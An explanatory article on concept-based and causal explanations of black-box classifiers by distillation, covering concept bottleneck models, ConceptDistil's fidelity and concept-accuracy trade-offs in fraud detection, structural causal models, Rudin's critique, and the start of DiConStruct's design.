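# Causal concept explanations of black-box classifiers by distillation: explanation quality, fidelity and the limits of causal claims

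## What is a concept-based causal explanation by distillation?

A concept-based causal explanation by distillation uses a second model to explain the output of a machine-learning classifier. The second model is trained to imitate the classifier's scores and built to reach each score through properties people already have words for, such as a suspicious device in an online payment or the shape of a bird's bill. The explanation is causal if the second model also contains equations for how those properties affect one another and the score. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) combined these parts in one system, though most of them are older.

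### A score of 0.8

Online retailers screen payments in stages. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a payment first passes through hand-written rules, and then a trained model gives it a risk score. The system accepts payments with very low scores, rejects those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a fraud analyst. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a merchant whose scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically accepted payments that scored under 500, which made up 82.1% of the total, and refused the 3.2% that scored above 617.

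Suppose an analyst at another merchant, with a wider review band, opens a payment with a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high, but she can't tell from it what to check. The usual remedy is a feature attribution, which lists the model's inputs and how much each one raised or lowered the score. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing one. Her list might show that a count of cards over seven days added 0.21 and an encoding of the browser version subtracted 0.04. Engineers choose such features because they improve prediction, and an analyst may not know what many of them mean.

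Amarasinghe and colleagues tested whether lists like this help. Three professional analysts reviewed real transactions, 500 in each condition. The explanations showed the six strongest features in red and green. The analysts took 51.3 seconds per transaction on average with the score alone and 67.3 seconds when they also had explanations from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. The added explanations did not measurably reduce the money lost through wrong decisions. The analysts were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Their decisions were about as good with lists of randomly chosen features as with the real lists. The study had only three analysts. They saw TreeSHAP before any other kind of explanation, so some of the extra time may have come from getting used to the display.

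A concept attribution is a number for how much a concept, rather than an input feature, contributed to one prediction. A concept is a human-defined property of an input, usually coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent. Balayan and colleagues worked with fraud analysts to draw up a taxonomy of concepts based on the patterns analysts look for. It includes "suspicious billing shipping", which covers "malformed address" and "malformed name", and reassuring patterns such as "good customer history". The analyst with the 0.8 payment might now get "suspicious payment, +0.4" and "suspicious customer, +0.3", both of which she knows how to investigate. The trial by Amarasinghe and colleagues tested only feature attributions, so we can't tell from it whether concept attributions would improve her decisions.

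### Explaining one model with another

The merchant's classifier is a black box in the sense that the explanation method uses only its inputs and output scores. The classifier could be a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. Its inputs and scores don't include labels for concepts such as "suspicious customer", so the concepts have to come from another source.

One option is to build a self-explaining model, a classifier that works through concepts from the start. Balayan and colleagues built a neural network in which one layer predicts the fraud concepts and the next uses those predictions to make the decision. A merchant who wants such explanations has to replace the old model. The other option is to keep the classifier and explain it after the fact, or post hoc, with a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the black box. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues,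 2022) does this for fraud. The first part of its surrogate predicts which concepts are present in a transaction, and the second part approximates the black-box score with a weighted sum of those predictions. The analyst gets a list of concepts and their contributions, while the old classifier still makes the decisions and performs as well as before. However, the explanation strictly describes the surrogate, and it applies to the black box only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

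Distillation trains one model on another model's output scores instead of on the true labels. It began as a way of shrinking models. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) traces it to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 used a group of models to label a large stock of unlabelled data and then trained a small network on those labels. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which used a large model's class probabilities as "soft targets" for a small model that would be easier to deploy. A soft target carries more information than a label. For example, two payments may both be labelled "fraud", but scores of 0.8 and 0.55 also show how differently the classifier treats them. When distillation is used for explanation, people need to be able to follow how the copy gets from concepts to a score, and its size hardly matters.

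The most common form is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as two functions applied in sequence. The first, g, maps an input x to a set of concept values, and the second, f, maps those values to a prediction, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In one application, x is a knee x-ray, g estimates ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f uses those ten values to grade the severity of arthritis. Since f receives only the output of g, a radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can overwrite that value and see the resulting grade. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still starts from the same two stages.

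Koh and colleagues trained f on true grades, so their model is self-explaining. Training the same architecture on a black box's scores instead produces a surrogate, a distilled CBM. It can succeed only if the chosen concepts are enough to reproduce the scores (completeness), and its predicted concept values may carry information beyond the concepts' meanings (leakage). *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods between these two approaches, which convert a layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck. These methods need access to the inside of the network, which a black-box setting rules out.

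### Task performance, fidelity and concept accuracy

A surrogate can be accurate in three senses, which are easy to mix up because papers tend to report all of them as percentages. Task performance is how well a model predicts the true labels, here whether a payment was fraudulent. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's scores match the black box's, whether or not the black box is right. Concept accuracy is how often the surrogate's concept predictions match the concept labels.

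Bento and colleagues and Moreira and colleagues both measure fidelity as 1 minus the mean absolute error. If the black box gives n cases the scores s₁ to sₙ, and the surrogate gives them ŝ₁ to ŝₙ, then

fidelity = 1 − ( |ŝ₁ − s₁| + … + |ŝₙ − sₙ| ) / n

Take three invented payments:

| Payment | Black-box score | Surrogate score | Absolute error | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | legitimate |
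| B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | fraud |
| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | legitimate |

The errors add up to 0.15, so their mean is 0.05 and fidelity is 0.95. With a cut-off at 0.5, however, both models get all three payments wrong, so their task performance on this sample is zero. A good surrogate for a bad classifier should reproduce the classifier's mistakes, so the zero is not a fault in the surrogate.

A fidelity of 95% is also less impressive than it sounds. A useless surrogate that gave every payment a score of 0.55 would have errors of 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and so a fidelity of about 83%. Where the classifier's scores are nearly all close together, such a surrogate may even exceed 95%. Only 2% of the payments in Bento and colleagues' fraud data were fraudulent, so a classifier could reasonably give most payments very low scores. They trained and tested their explainers on a sample of the most uncertain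 transactions, which removes the easy cases. Averaging can also hide a large error on a single payment. Errors of 0, 0 and 0.15 give a fidelity of 95%, but the third payment might be the one an analyst is asking about.

Concept accuracy is harder to compare between papers. Moreira and colleagues count a concept as predicted when its score exceeds 0.5, then average the share of correct predictions over all concepts. Bento and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random transaction with the concept above a random one without it. A score of 78% on one measure can't be converted into a score on the other. Concept accuracy also depends on how the labels were made. For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every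 crow was given that label. A model can then be scored as correct for predicting black wings in a photograph where the wings aren't visible.

None of the three quantities guarantees another. For example, a surrogate can match the classifier's score of 0.8 almost exactly but attribute it to suspicious items, when any analyst would attribute it to the customer's payment history.

### Structural causal models

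In a plain CBM, each concept contributes directly to the prediction, without affecting the other concepts. Fraud concepts are not so independent. Balayan and colleagues translated fraud rules into concepts, and they treated one rule, for users who had tried several different cards in the past week, as evidence of both a suspicious customer and a suspicious payment. If the customer is part of the reason the payment looks suspicious, an analyst may want to know how much of the score is due to the customer in total.

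The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the structural causal model (SCM), a framework that makes such relations explicit. An SCM is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise term, called an exogenous variable, stands for everything outside the model that affects that variable. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which may not contain cycles. Moreira and colleagues require the exogenous variables to be independent of one another, since a dependence between two of them would point to a common cause missing from the model.

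In this small invented SCM for the analyst's payment, K is "suspicious customer", P is "suspicious payment" and S is the score. To keep the arithmetic simple, concepts can take any value from 0 to 1.

- K = u_K
- P = 0.5 × K + u_P
- S = 0.1 + 0.3 × K + 0.4 × P

The graph has the arrows K → P, K → S and P → S. For this payment, K and P are both 1, so S = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8.

An intervention, written do(C := a), sets the variable C to the value a and cuts C's links to its causes. Under do(P := 0), P = 0 replaces the second equation, and the score drops to 0.4. K stays at 1, because changing an effect does not change its causes. If we instead observed a payment with P = 0, we would also revise our guess about K, because a low P is some evidence that the customer was not suspicious.

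The analyst naturally wants to know what score this payment would have received if the customer had not been suspicious. This is a counterfactual question about a single case, and Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps.

1. Abduction: work out which exogenous values produced the case. Here u_K = 1, and u_P = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. Action: intervene on the model, here with do(K := 0).
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the exogenous values from the first step. P becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and S becomes 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3.

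The first step, abduction, ties the answer to this particular payment. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that without abduction, the same procedure gives the effect of an intervention on cases in general. For example, if u_P averages 0.2 over all payments, do(K := 0) gives an average score of 0.18, which is of little use to someone reviewing this payment.

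The score S fell from 0.8 to 0.3, so the total effect of setting K to 0 is −0.5. This includes the effect of any resulting change in P, which lies downstream of K. Holding P at its old value of 1 gives S = 0.5 and a direct effect of −0.3. The remaining −0.2 comes through P, the payment concept. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, recalls an example where this difference matters a great deal. A birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill's total effect on a group of women may therefore look harmless even if its direct effect is not. The total effect also varies between populations with the chance of getting pregnant, while the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship.

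In a linear model like the one above, the direct effect is the same whatever level the intermediate variable is held at. In other models the level matters, and Pearl distinguishes two ways to choose it. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when under treatment, and the treatment works only together with aspirin. The "natural" direct effect is measured with aspirin held at the level the patient takes without treatment. That level is none, so the effect is zero. If aspirin is instead held at some dose chosen in advance, the treatment does have a direct effect, called the "controlled" direct effect. An explanation that reports a direct effect is therefore incomplete unless it also states the level at which the other concepts are held.

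The results of these calculations depend on the exact equations as well as the graph. If noise multiplied the customer's influence instead of adding to it, so that P = K × u_P, the graph would be the same, and with u_P = 1 the new equation would fit the observed payment just as well. But do(K := 0) would now lower P to 0 and give a score of 0.1, whereas the first model gave 0.3. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on such details, including how the noise enters. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) likewise stresses that every causal or counterfactual claim is conditional on assumptions. When the right equations are unknown, it is sometimes possible to compute the range of answers that all admissible equations would give. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen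 and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into young and old. For one woman whom the classifier had labelled young, the probability that it would have labelled her old, had she been old, lay between 0.121 and 0.138, a narrow range that still assumes the graph is correct.

### Three causal questions

"Suspicious customer raises the score" sounds like one claim, but it can be an answer to three different questions.

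One question is how the concepts affect each other and the outcome in the world, outside any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling and arthritis. The two occur together, so a model may well predict arthritis from swelling, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis. Overwriting the swelling value in their model still changes its prediction. They say that their interventions concern a predicted concept within the model, not the concept in reality.

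Another is about the black box: how does its score change when a concept in the input changes? Answering it takes an altered input, such as the same transaction with different device data, and a second run of the classifier. For images this means generating a new picture. Bjøru and colleagues took faces without gray hair that their classifier had labelled young, used a generative network to turn the hair gray, and found that the label switched to old in 31.8% of cases. Adding glasses switched it in 0.2%. (The gray-haired pictures were of visibly poorer quality, which may account for part of the first figure.)

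Answering the black-box question about a total effect also requires answering the world question, because we have to decide which other concepts should change along with the first. Bjøru and colleagues, for example, took young women without makeup whom another classifier had labelled unattractive, and estimated the probability that makeup would reverse the label. It was 0.353 when only the makeup changed, and 0.410 when makeup could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows in their causal model.

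The remaining question is how the surrogate's score changes when someone sets one of its concept values and recomputes the rest. This is by far the easiest question to answer, because it takes only a little arithmetic, as in the example with K and P, and no new inputs. Moreira and colleagues obtain their concept attributions this way. The answer is exact for the surrogate but may be wrong for the black box. For example, a black box might use only the delivery address, while fraudsters nearly always combine an odd address with an odd device. A surrogate with a concept for the device and none for the address could then reproduce the scores very well. Setting "suspicious device" to 0 in the surrogate would cut its score sharply, but sending the black box the same payment with ordinary device data would not change the black box's score. Fidelity would not reveal this discrepancy, because it compares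 the two models on payments as they came in, and in those the odd device and the odd address almost always occur together.

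## Why do concept explanations cost accuracy, and what does distillation change?

A classifier that works through fraud concepts would give the analyst her explanation directly, but the merchant would probably catch less fraud with it. Bento and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier on an online retailer's payments. With each classifier set to flag 5% of legitimate payments (a 5% false positive rate), they measured recall, the share of fraudulent payments it caught. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, reached 68.31%, an ordinary neural network 65.55%, and a self-explaining concept model 60.59%. If 2% of the million test payments were fraudulent, as in the data overall, LightGBM caught about 1,500 more frauds than the concept model.

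About a third of that gap has nothing to do with concepts, since LightGBM also beat the ordinary network, as tree-based models often do on tabular data. The rest, about five percentage points of recall, is the difference between the two neural networks.

### Competing gradients and a narrow bottleneck

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce a loss, a measure of its errors. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. A network that predicts both a label and concepts has a loss for each, F₁ and F₂, and training usually minimises a weighted sum, F₁ + λF₂. Some parameters serve both tasks, so a change that reduces one loss may increase the other.

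*CORD* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, calls this gradient conflict. Let u be the gradient of F₁ and v the gradient of λF₂. A small step of size η along −(u + v) changes F₁ by about −η(u·u + u·v). If u·v is negative, F₁ falls by less than it would for a step along −u alone. Suppose a network has two parameters, with u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.6, 0.8). Then u·u = v·v = 1 and u·v = −0.6, so F₁ and the weighted concept loss each fall by 0.4η instead of η. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that usually no single solution is best for every task unless the tasks are perfectly related. Bento and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of self-explaining models to such trade-offs.

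A bottleneck can lower accuracy even without any such conflict. The second stage of a CBM receives only one number per concept for each input. As Margeloiu pointed out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), this may discard information that the experts' concepts don't capture. Two payments with identical values for all the fraud concepts must get the same score, even if one came from a card that thieves had been testing. Training the second stage for longer would not help, because its input is the same for both payments.

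Koh and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the two causes. They trained CBMs in three ways. Independent training fits the second stage to the true concept labels, while sequential training fits it to the predictions of the already trained first stage. Joint training fits both stages at once, using a weighted sum of their losses. For comparison, they also trained a standard network without concepts and a multitask network, which predicts the concepts as an extra output but does not have to predict the label from them.

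| Model | Bird species, error rate | Knee x-rays, error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask network | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 0.435 |

(The x-ray column gives the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.)

The multitask network, which had two losses but no bottleneck, made the fewest errors on the bird data. The sequential CBM made the most, although none of its parameters were trained on both losses. The extra errors here therefore came from the bottleneck rather than from competing gradients. The joint CBM closed much of the gap because the label loss could change its concept scores. Even so, its concept error was only 3.1%, against 3.4% for the other two CBMs.

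On the x-rays the bottleneck cost nothing. Radiologists use the ten clinical signs when they assign the grade, so a model that keeps only those signs loses little of importance. It may even learn faster: with about a quarter of the training data, the sequential CBM did as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues worked out why in a simple linear case, where the label depends on the d inputs only through k concepts. Call the variance of the noise in the concepts σ_C² and in the label σ_Y². With enough data, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

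( (k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² )

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, this comes to (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck removes at least 90% of the excess error. The result assumes that the concepts contain everything relevant to the label, and a merchant with a handful of fraud concepts can't assume that.

### Ways around the bottleneck

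If the bottleneck discards information, one remedy is to let some of it bypass the bottleneck. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) turned trained networks into CBMs by projecting their embeddings, the lists of numbers in a late layer, onto directions that represent concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. They then froze the concept part and added a residual path, a second predictor that uses the full embedding to correct the concept-based score. Accuracy rose to 68.0%. For skin lesions, the residual path was hardly needed, because using only eight concepts lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.963 to just 0.947. Adding the residual path raised it to 0.962.

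Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual path mainly changed concept-based predictions that were wrong. This helps accuracy, but the concepts fail to explain the changed predictions. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested adding a residual path on several datasets where post-hoc CBMs had responded poorly to corrected concept values. Performance improved slightly, but the response to corrections did not improve significantly.

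*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) widened the bottleneck instead. A plain CBM might pass on a single number for each concept, such as 0.9 for "white wings". The 2022 model computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, and here would pass on the mixture 0.9c⁺ + 0.1c⁻. A person who sees that the wings are not white can switch the mixture to c⁻ alone. Across the paper's five datasets, the model matched or beat networks trained without concepts, with concept accuracy similar to that of plain CBMs. The paper calls it the first concept-based model without a trade-off between task accuracy, interpretability and response to corrections.

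The extra accuracy comes from the vectors, which are hard to interpret. The network computes a new c⁺ for each photograph, so two birds with the same value for every concept can still have different vectors. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) could not reconstruct such a model's predictions on the standard bird dataset from its concept scores alone, because the missing information about the species was in the vectors.

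Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat both residual paths and concept vectors as side channels. They measure a model's independence from its side channel by replacing the channel's content with something unrelated to the input and counting how many predictions stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Adding a penalty for this reliance sometimes barely reduced accuracy. In one linear model that classified celebrity faces as young or not, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%, while the large weights moved from unnamed neurons to concepts such as gray hair. But on a task that involved adding handwritten digits, models with simple predictors were either accurate or independent of the side channel, never both. The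 concepts were sufficient there too, but the simple predictors couldn't combine them correctly without the side channel.

How much accuracy a plain CBM loses depends mostly on the concept set. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by removing concepts. In a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, a strict CBM that passes on only zeros and ones reached 92.30% accuracy with all 85 concepts, against 92.93% for a black box. With nine concepts it fell to 68.20%, while a black box stayed at 92.50%. The concept embedding model still reached 91.87%, and so did a version of their own model, which has a residual path that responds when someone corrects a concept. But when they made that path large, with 500 residual variables, and used no special training, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy.

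Even the "complete" results somewhat overstate CBMs' performance. Koh and colleagues' majority vote gave each bird species its own fixed combination of concept labels, so a model that recognises the species can infer the concepts from it. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on annotators' labels for individual photographs, the best identified only 37.5% of the birds, although published concept models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. But joint training on the species label made more information about the species recoverable from the concept scores and lowered concept accuracy. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that CBMs often perform significantly worse than black boxes after researchers control for leakage.

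Distillation can recover part of the lost accuracy, but it can't supply information that the concepts leave out. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained a CBM jointly on the true labels and the scores of an opaque teacher, a linear classifier with access to the full image embedding. On a 100-class set of photographs, accuracy rose from 82.27% to 85.47%, about a third of the way to the teacher's 91.30%. On photographs of places, it rose from 33.64% to 35.44%, compared with the teacher's 47.33%.

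Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, derive the concepts from the teacher as well. Their method starts from thousands of unnamed patterns in a network's embeddings and repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the remaining differences from the teacher's scores. The resulting models stayed close to the black box with far fewer concepts than comparable methods. The concepts are named last, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names. This approach suits someone who wants to know what a network has learned better than it suits a fraud analyst, who needs explanations in the vocabulary she already uses.

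### How ConceptDistil computes a score

Bento and colleagues kept the analysts' vocabulary without changing the classifier. Their surrogate, ConceptDistil, consists of two neural networks that receive the same transaction data as the black box. It uses six concepts: good customer history, high-speed ordering, and suspicious delivery, device, email and items.

1. The concept model passes the transaction through several layers that all concepts share, then through separate layers for each concept. It produces six predictions, ŷ₁ to ŷ₆, each between 0 and 1.
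2. The attention network produces six raw numbers, e₁ to e₆. A softmax function turns them into weights, αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₆)), which are all positive and add up to 1.
3. The surrogate's score is the weighted sum ŝ = α₁ŷ₁ + … + α₆ŷ₆.

For the analyst's payment with a score of 0.8, the calculation might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Concept | Prediction | Weight | Contribution |
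|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious device | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Suspicious email | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Suspicious items | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Good customer history | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.800 |

The analyst sees both the predictions, which are about the payment, and the contributions, which are about its score.

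Contributions in this formula are never negative, because predictions and weights are never negative. A good customer history should lower a fraud score, but here it can only add to it. For a trusted customer, the surrogate can reach a low score only by giving most of the weight to suspicious concepts with low predictions. The analyst would then see several small positive numbers and no sign that the history had counted in the customer's favour.

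The weights also depend on the whole transaction, not just on the six predictions. If the attention network swapped the weights of "suspicious device" and "suspicious items" in the table, the score would drop from 0.80 to about 0.46, even though every concept prediction stayed the same. By changing only the weights, the surrogate can produce any score between its lowest and its highest concept prediction. Debot and Marra count input-dependent concept weights as a side channel in a similar model, and by the same reasoning ConceptDistil has one too. A close match between the surrogate and the black box is therefore weak evidence that the six concepts account for the black box's score.

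### One loss for two jobs

Joint training of the two networks minimises

L = λ × L_distillation + (1 − λ) × L_concepts

The first term compares the surrogate's score with the black box's score. The second compares the concept predictions with the concept labels and averages over the six concepts. Both terms use cross-entropy, a standard loss for probabilities that penalises confident errors heavily. (In Koh and colleagues' joint CBM, λ multiplies the concept loss instead, so a high λ there has the opposite effect.)

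At λ = 1, the concept labels have no influence, so "suspicious device" is only a name for one of six numbers. At λ = 0, the concept model learns from the labels, but nothing trains the attention weights, so the score is arbitrary. Bento and colleagues trained about 400 surrogates of LightGBM with random values of λ between 0 and 1. Higher values tended to give better fidelity but worse concept predictions. Most of the surrogates on the Pareto frontier, those that no other surrogate beat on both measures, had a λ near 0.5.

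They worried that joint training would let the distillation loss spoil concepts the network had already learned, which they call task contamination. Two variants prevent this. The "no gradient" variant trains both parts together but stops the distillation loss from changing the concept model. The two-stage variant trains the concept model first and then trains the attention network on its fixed predictions, much like Koh and colleagues' sequential CBM.

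### Concept teachers

Computing the concept loss requires concept labels, which the retailer's data lacked. Fraud analysts annotated 2,643 transactions, far too few to train a large network. Bento and colleagues used 1,934 of them to train "concept teachers", random forests (averages of many decision trees) that estimate the probability that a concept is present. They used another 203 to tune the teachers and kept 506 for testing. The teachers then labelled the rest of the data, including the 460,000 transactions for training the surrogate. By the paper's own figures, annotating 2,643 transactions instead of about 500,000 reduced the work by a factor of about 190, not by the "more than three orders of magnitude" that Bento and colleagues report.

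Unlike the surrogate, the teachers could use information that appears only during or after a review, such as which fraud rules a payment had triggered and what the analyst had decided. Even so, they reached a mean area under the ROC curve (AUC) of only 75.72% on the test annotations, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network trained on the teachers' labels, without the extra information, reached 78.12%. Bento and colleagues attribute the improvement to the much larger training set. A larger training set can make a student more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are partly random and average out over many examples. The student would still learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as labelling every new email address suspicious.

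However, the test set had only 506 transactions. The rarest concept, high-speed ordering, was present in 11.33% of the annotated transactions, which would be fewer than 60 in the test set. With so few cases and no error bars, a difference of one or two points in AUC could be due to chance.

### What the surrogate lost

Bento and colleagues distilled both LightGBM and the ordinary neural network. For comparison, they also trained the concept-only network just described and a plain student model that learns to match the scores without concepts.

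| Model | LightGBM: fidelity | LightGBM: concept AUC | Neural network: fidelity | Neural network: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain student | 93.31% | – | 98.44% | – |
| Concept-only network | – | 78.12% | – | 78.12% |
| ConceptDistil, joint | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| ConceptDistil, no gradient | 87.20% | 76.28% | 95.26% | 77.58% |
| ConceptDistil, two-stage | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |

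Most of the joint surrogate's error on LightGBM comes from using a neural network to imitate decision trees. The joint surrogate's scores were off by 0.086 on average, while those of the plain student, which has no concept explanations, were off by 0.067. A collection of decision trees is hard for a neural network to imitate because its scores jump at thresholds. Another neural network is much easier to imitate, as the right half of the table shows. Adding concept explanations increased the average error by about 0.019 for LightGBM and 0.013 for the neural network.

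The evidence that the distillation and concept losses conflict is weaker than Bento and colleagues suggest. They take the table as confirmation of a trade-off between fidelity and concept prediction, since the specialised models beat the joint surrogate on both. But if the distillation loss were harming concept prediction, blocking its effect on the concept model should have helped. For LightGBM, concept AUC was 76.28% with the block and 76.43% without it. For the neural network, the block raised concept AUC by only 0.4 points. The block also lowered fidelity, by 4.2 points for LightGBM. Letting the black box's scores shape the concept model therefore made the imitation much better and had little measurable effect on how well the model ranked payments by concept. It may still have changed what information the concept scores contain, which AUC would not necessarily reveal.

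LightGBM still catches 68.31% of fraud, because the surrogate doesn't change its decisions. That figure is not in the table, but it is the important one for the merchant. Adding concepts to a self-explaining model lowers task performance, which affects every customer and every fraudster, whereas using a surrogate lowers fidelity instead, which affects the people who read the explanations. Moreira and colleagues later tested both a self-explaining CBM and a distilled one.

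The loss of recall and the loss of fidelity can't be measured in a common unit. Losing 7.7 points of recall means missed frauds, while a fidelity of 91.43% means explaining scores that differ, slightly or badly, from those of the black box. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the explanations are for.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is a bad trade when the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a surrogate can never have perfect fidelity, because if it did, it could replace the original. An explainer that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If users can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, or the black box.

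ConceptDistil's 91.43% is an average of how closely the surrogate's scores match the black box's, so it does not mean that 8.57% of the explanations are wrong. There may still be a few large errors, but the merchant can find them because both models score every payment. If the black box gives a payment 0.80 and the surrogate gives it 0.45, the merchant can withhold the explanation from the analyst. This partly answers the objection, but some payments would then go unexplained, and they might well be the unusual ones where the analyst most needs help.

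Rudin also argues that a surrogate may reach the right score for the wrong reasons, which comparing scores would not reveal. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate that used race could match its scores closely and still misrepresent how it computes them. She would call the output of most explainers "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That description fits ConceptDistil, since nothing in its training requires its weights to reflect how LightGBM computes a score.

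Rudin instead proposes using a model that people can understand in the first place. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for tables of meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models led to larger gains because it exposed faults in the data.

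Fraud data is also a table of features, and Bento and colleagues' self-explaining model, a neural network with a concept bottleneck, had much lower recall on it than LightGBM. They did not try what Rudin recommends, which is a short list of rules or a sparse scoring system, refined over several rounds of work on the data. Their result is therefore not a clear counterexample, because a better interpretable model might have matched LightGBM.

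Until someone builds that better model, a merchant who gives up LightGBM to get explanations will miss frauds that LightGBM would have caught. Adding a surrogate instead keeps the recall but, as Rudin warns, leaves the merchant with two models to troubleshoot. ConceptDistil also depends on six concept teachers, so a misleading "suspicious device" explanation could come from the attention weights, the concept model, a teacher or the original annotations.

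## How does DiConStruct build a causal model of a single prediction?

ConceptDistil gives the fraud analyst a list of contributions that are never negative, and it doesn't relate the concepts to one another. DiConStruct, which Moreira and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference on causal learning, replaces ConceptDistil's weighted sum with a structural causal model. They tested it on the same retailer's fraud scores, with the same six concepts, and on a classifier that identifies warblers in bird photographs, with seven concepts such as bill length and shape.

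### What goes in and what comes out

Training requires a set of instances, the black box's score and concept labels for each instance, and a causal graph that connects the concepts to one another and to the score. The concept labels for the fraud data come from concept teachers, so a typical label is a probability such as 0.7 rather than a yes or no. DiConStruct finds neither the concepts nor the graph, and in a 2024 seminar Moreira and colleagues described both as known a priori. Experts can draw the graph or an algorithm can estimate it from data, but this choice raises problems. In the graphs Moreira and colleagues used, no arrow leaves the score, because a fraud score can't make a device suspicious.

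Once trained, the surrogate takes a payment as input and returns a prediction for each concept, its own estimate of the black box's score, and a strength for every arrow. It does this in one pass, with no further calls to the black box.

The surrogate has two parts. An exogenous network takes the payment as input and computes a noise term for each concept. The structural causal model then uses those noise terms to compute the concepts and finally the score, in the order set by the graph.

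### Noise terms from a neural network

In the three-step procedure for counterfactuals, abduction works backwards from observed values to the noise that must have produced them. DiConStruct instead uses an exogenous network to predict the noise terms u₁ to u_K directly from the payment's features, with one number between 0 and 1 for each of the K concepts. Like ConceptDistil's concept model, this network has layers shared by all concepts, followed by separate layers for each concept. For the bird data, its input is 512 numbers from the same pre-trained image network that the black box was built on.

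The noise term u_k should capture whatever in the payment is relevant to concept k but does not come through k's parents in the graph. If "suspicious device" has no parents, its noise term has to account for the whole concept. If "high-speed ordering" has "suspicious device" as a parent, its noise term only needs to account for what that parent does not explain.

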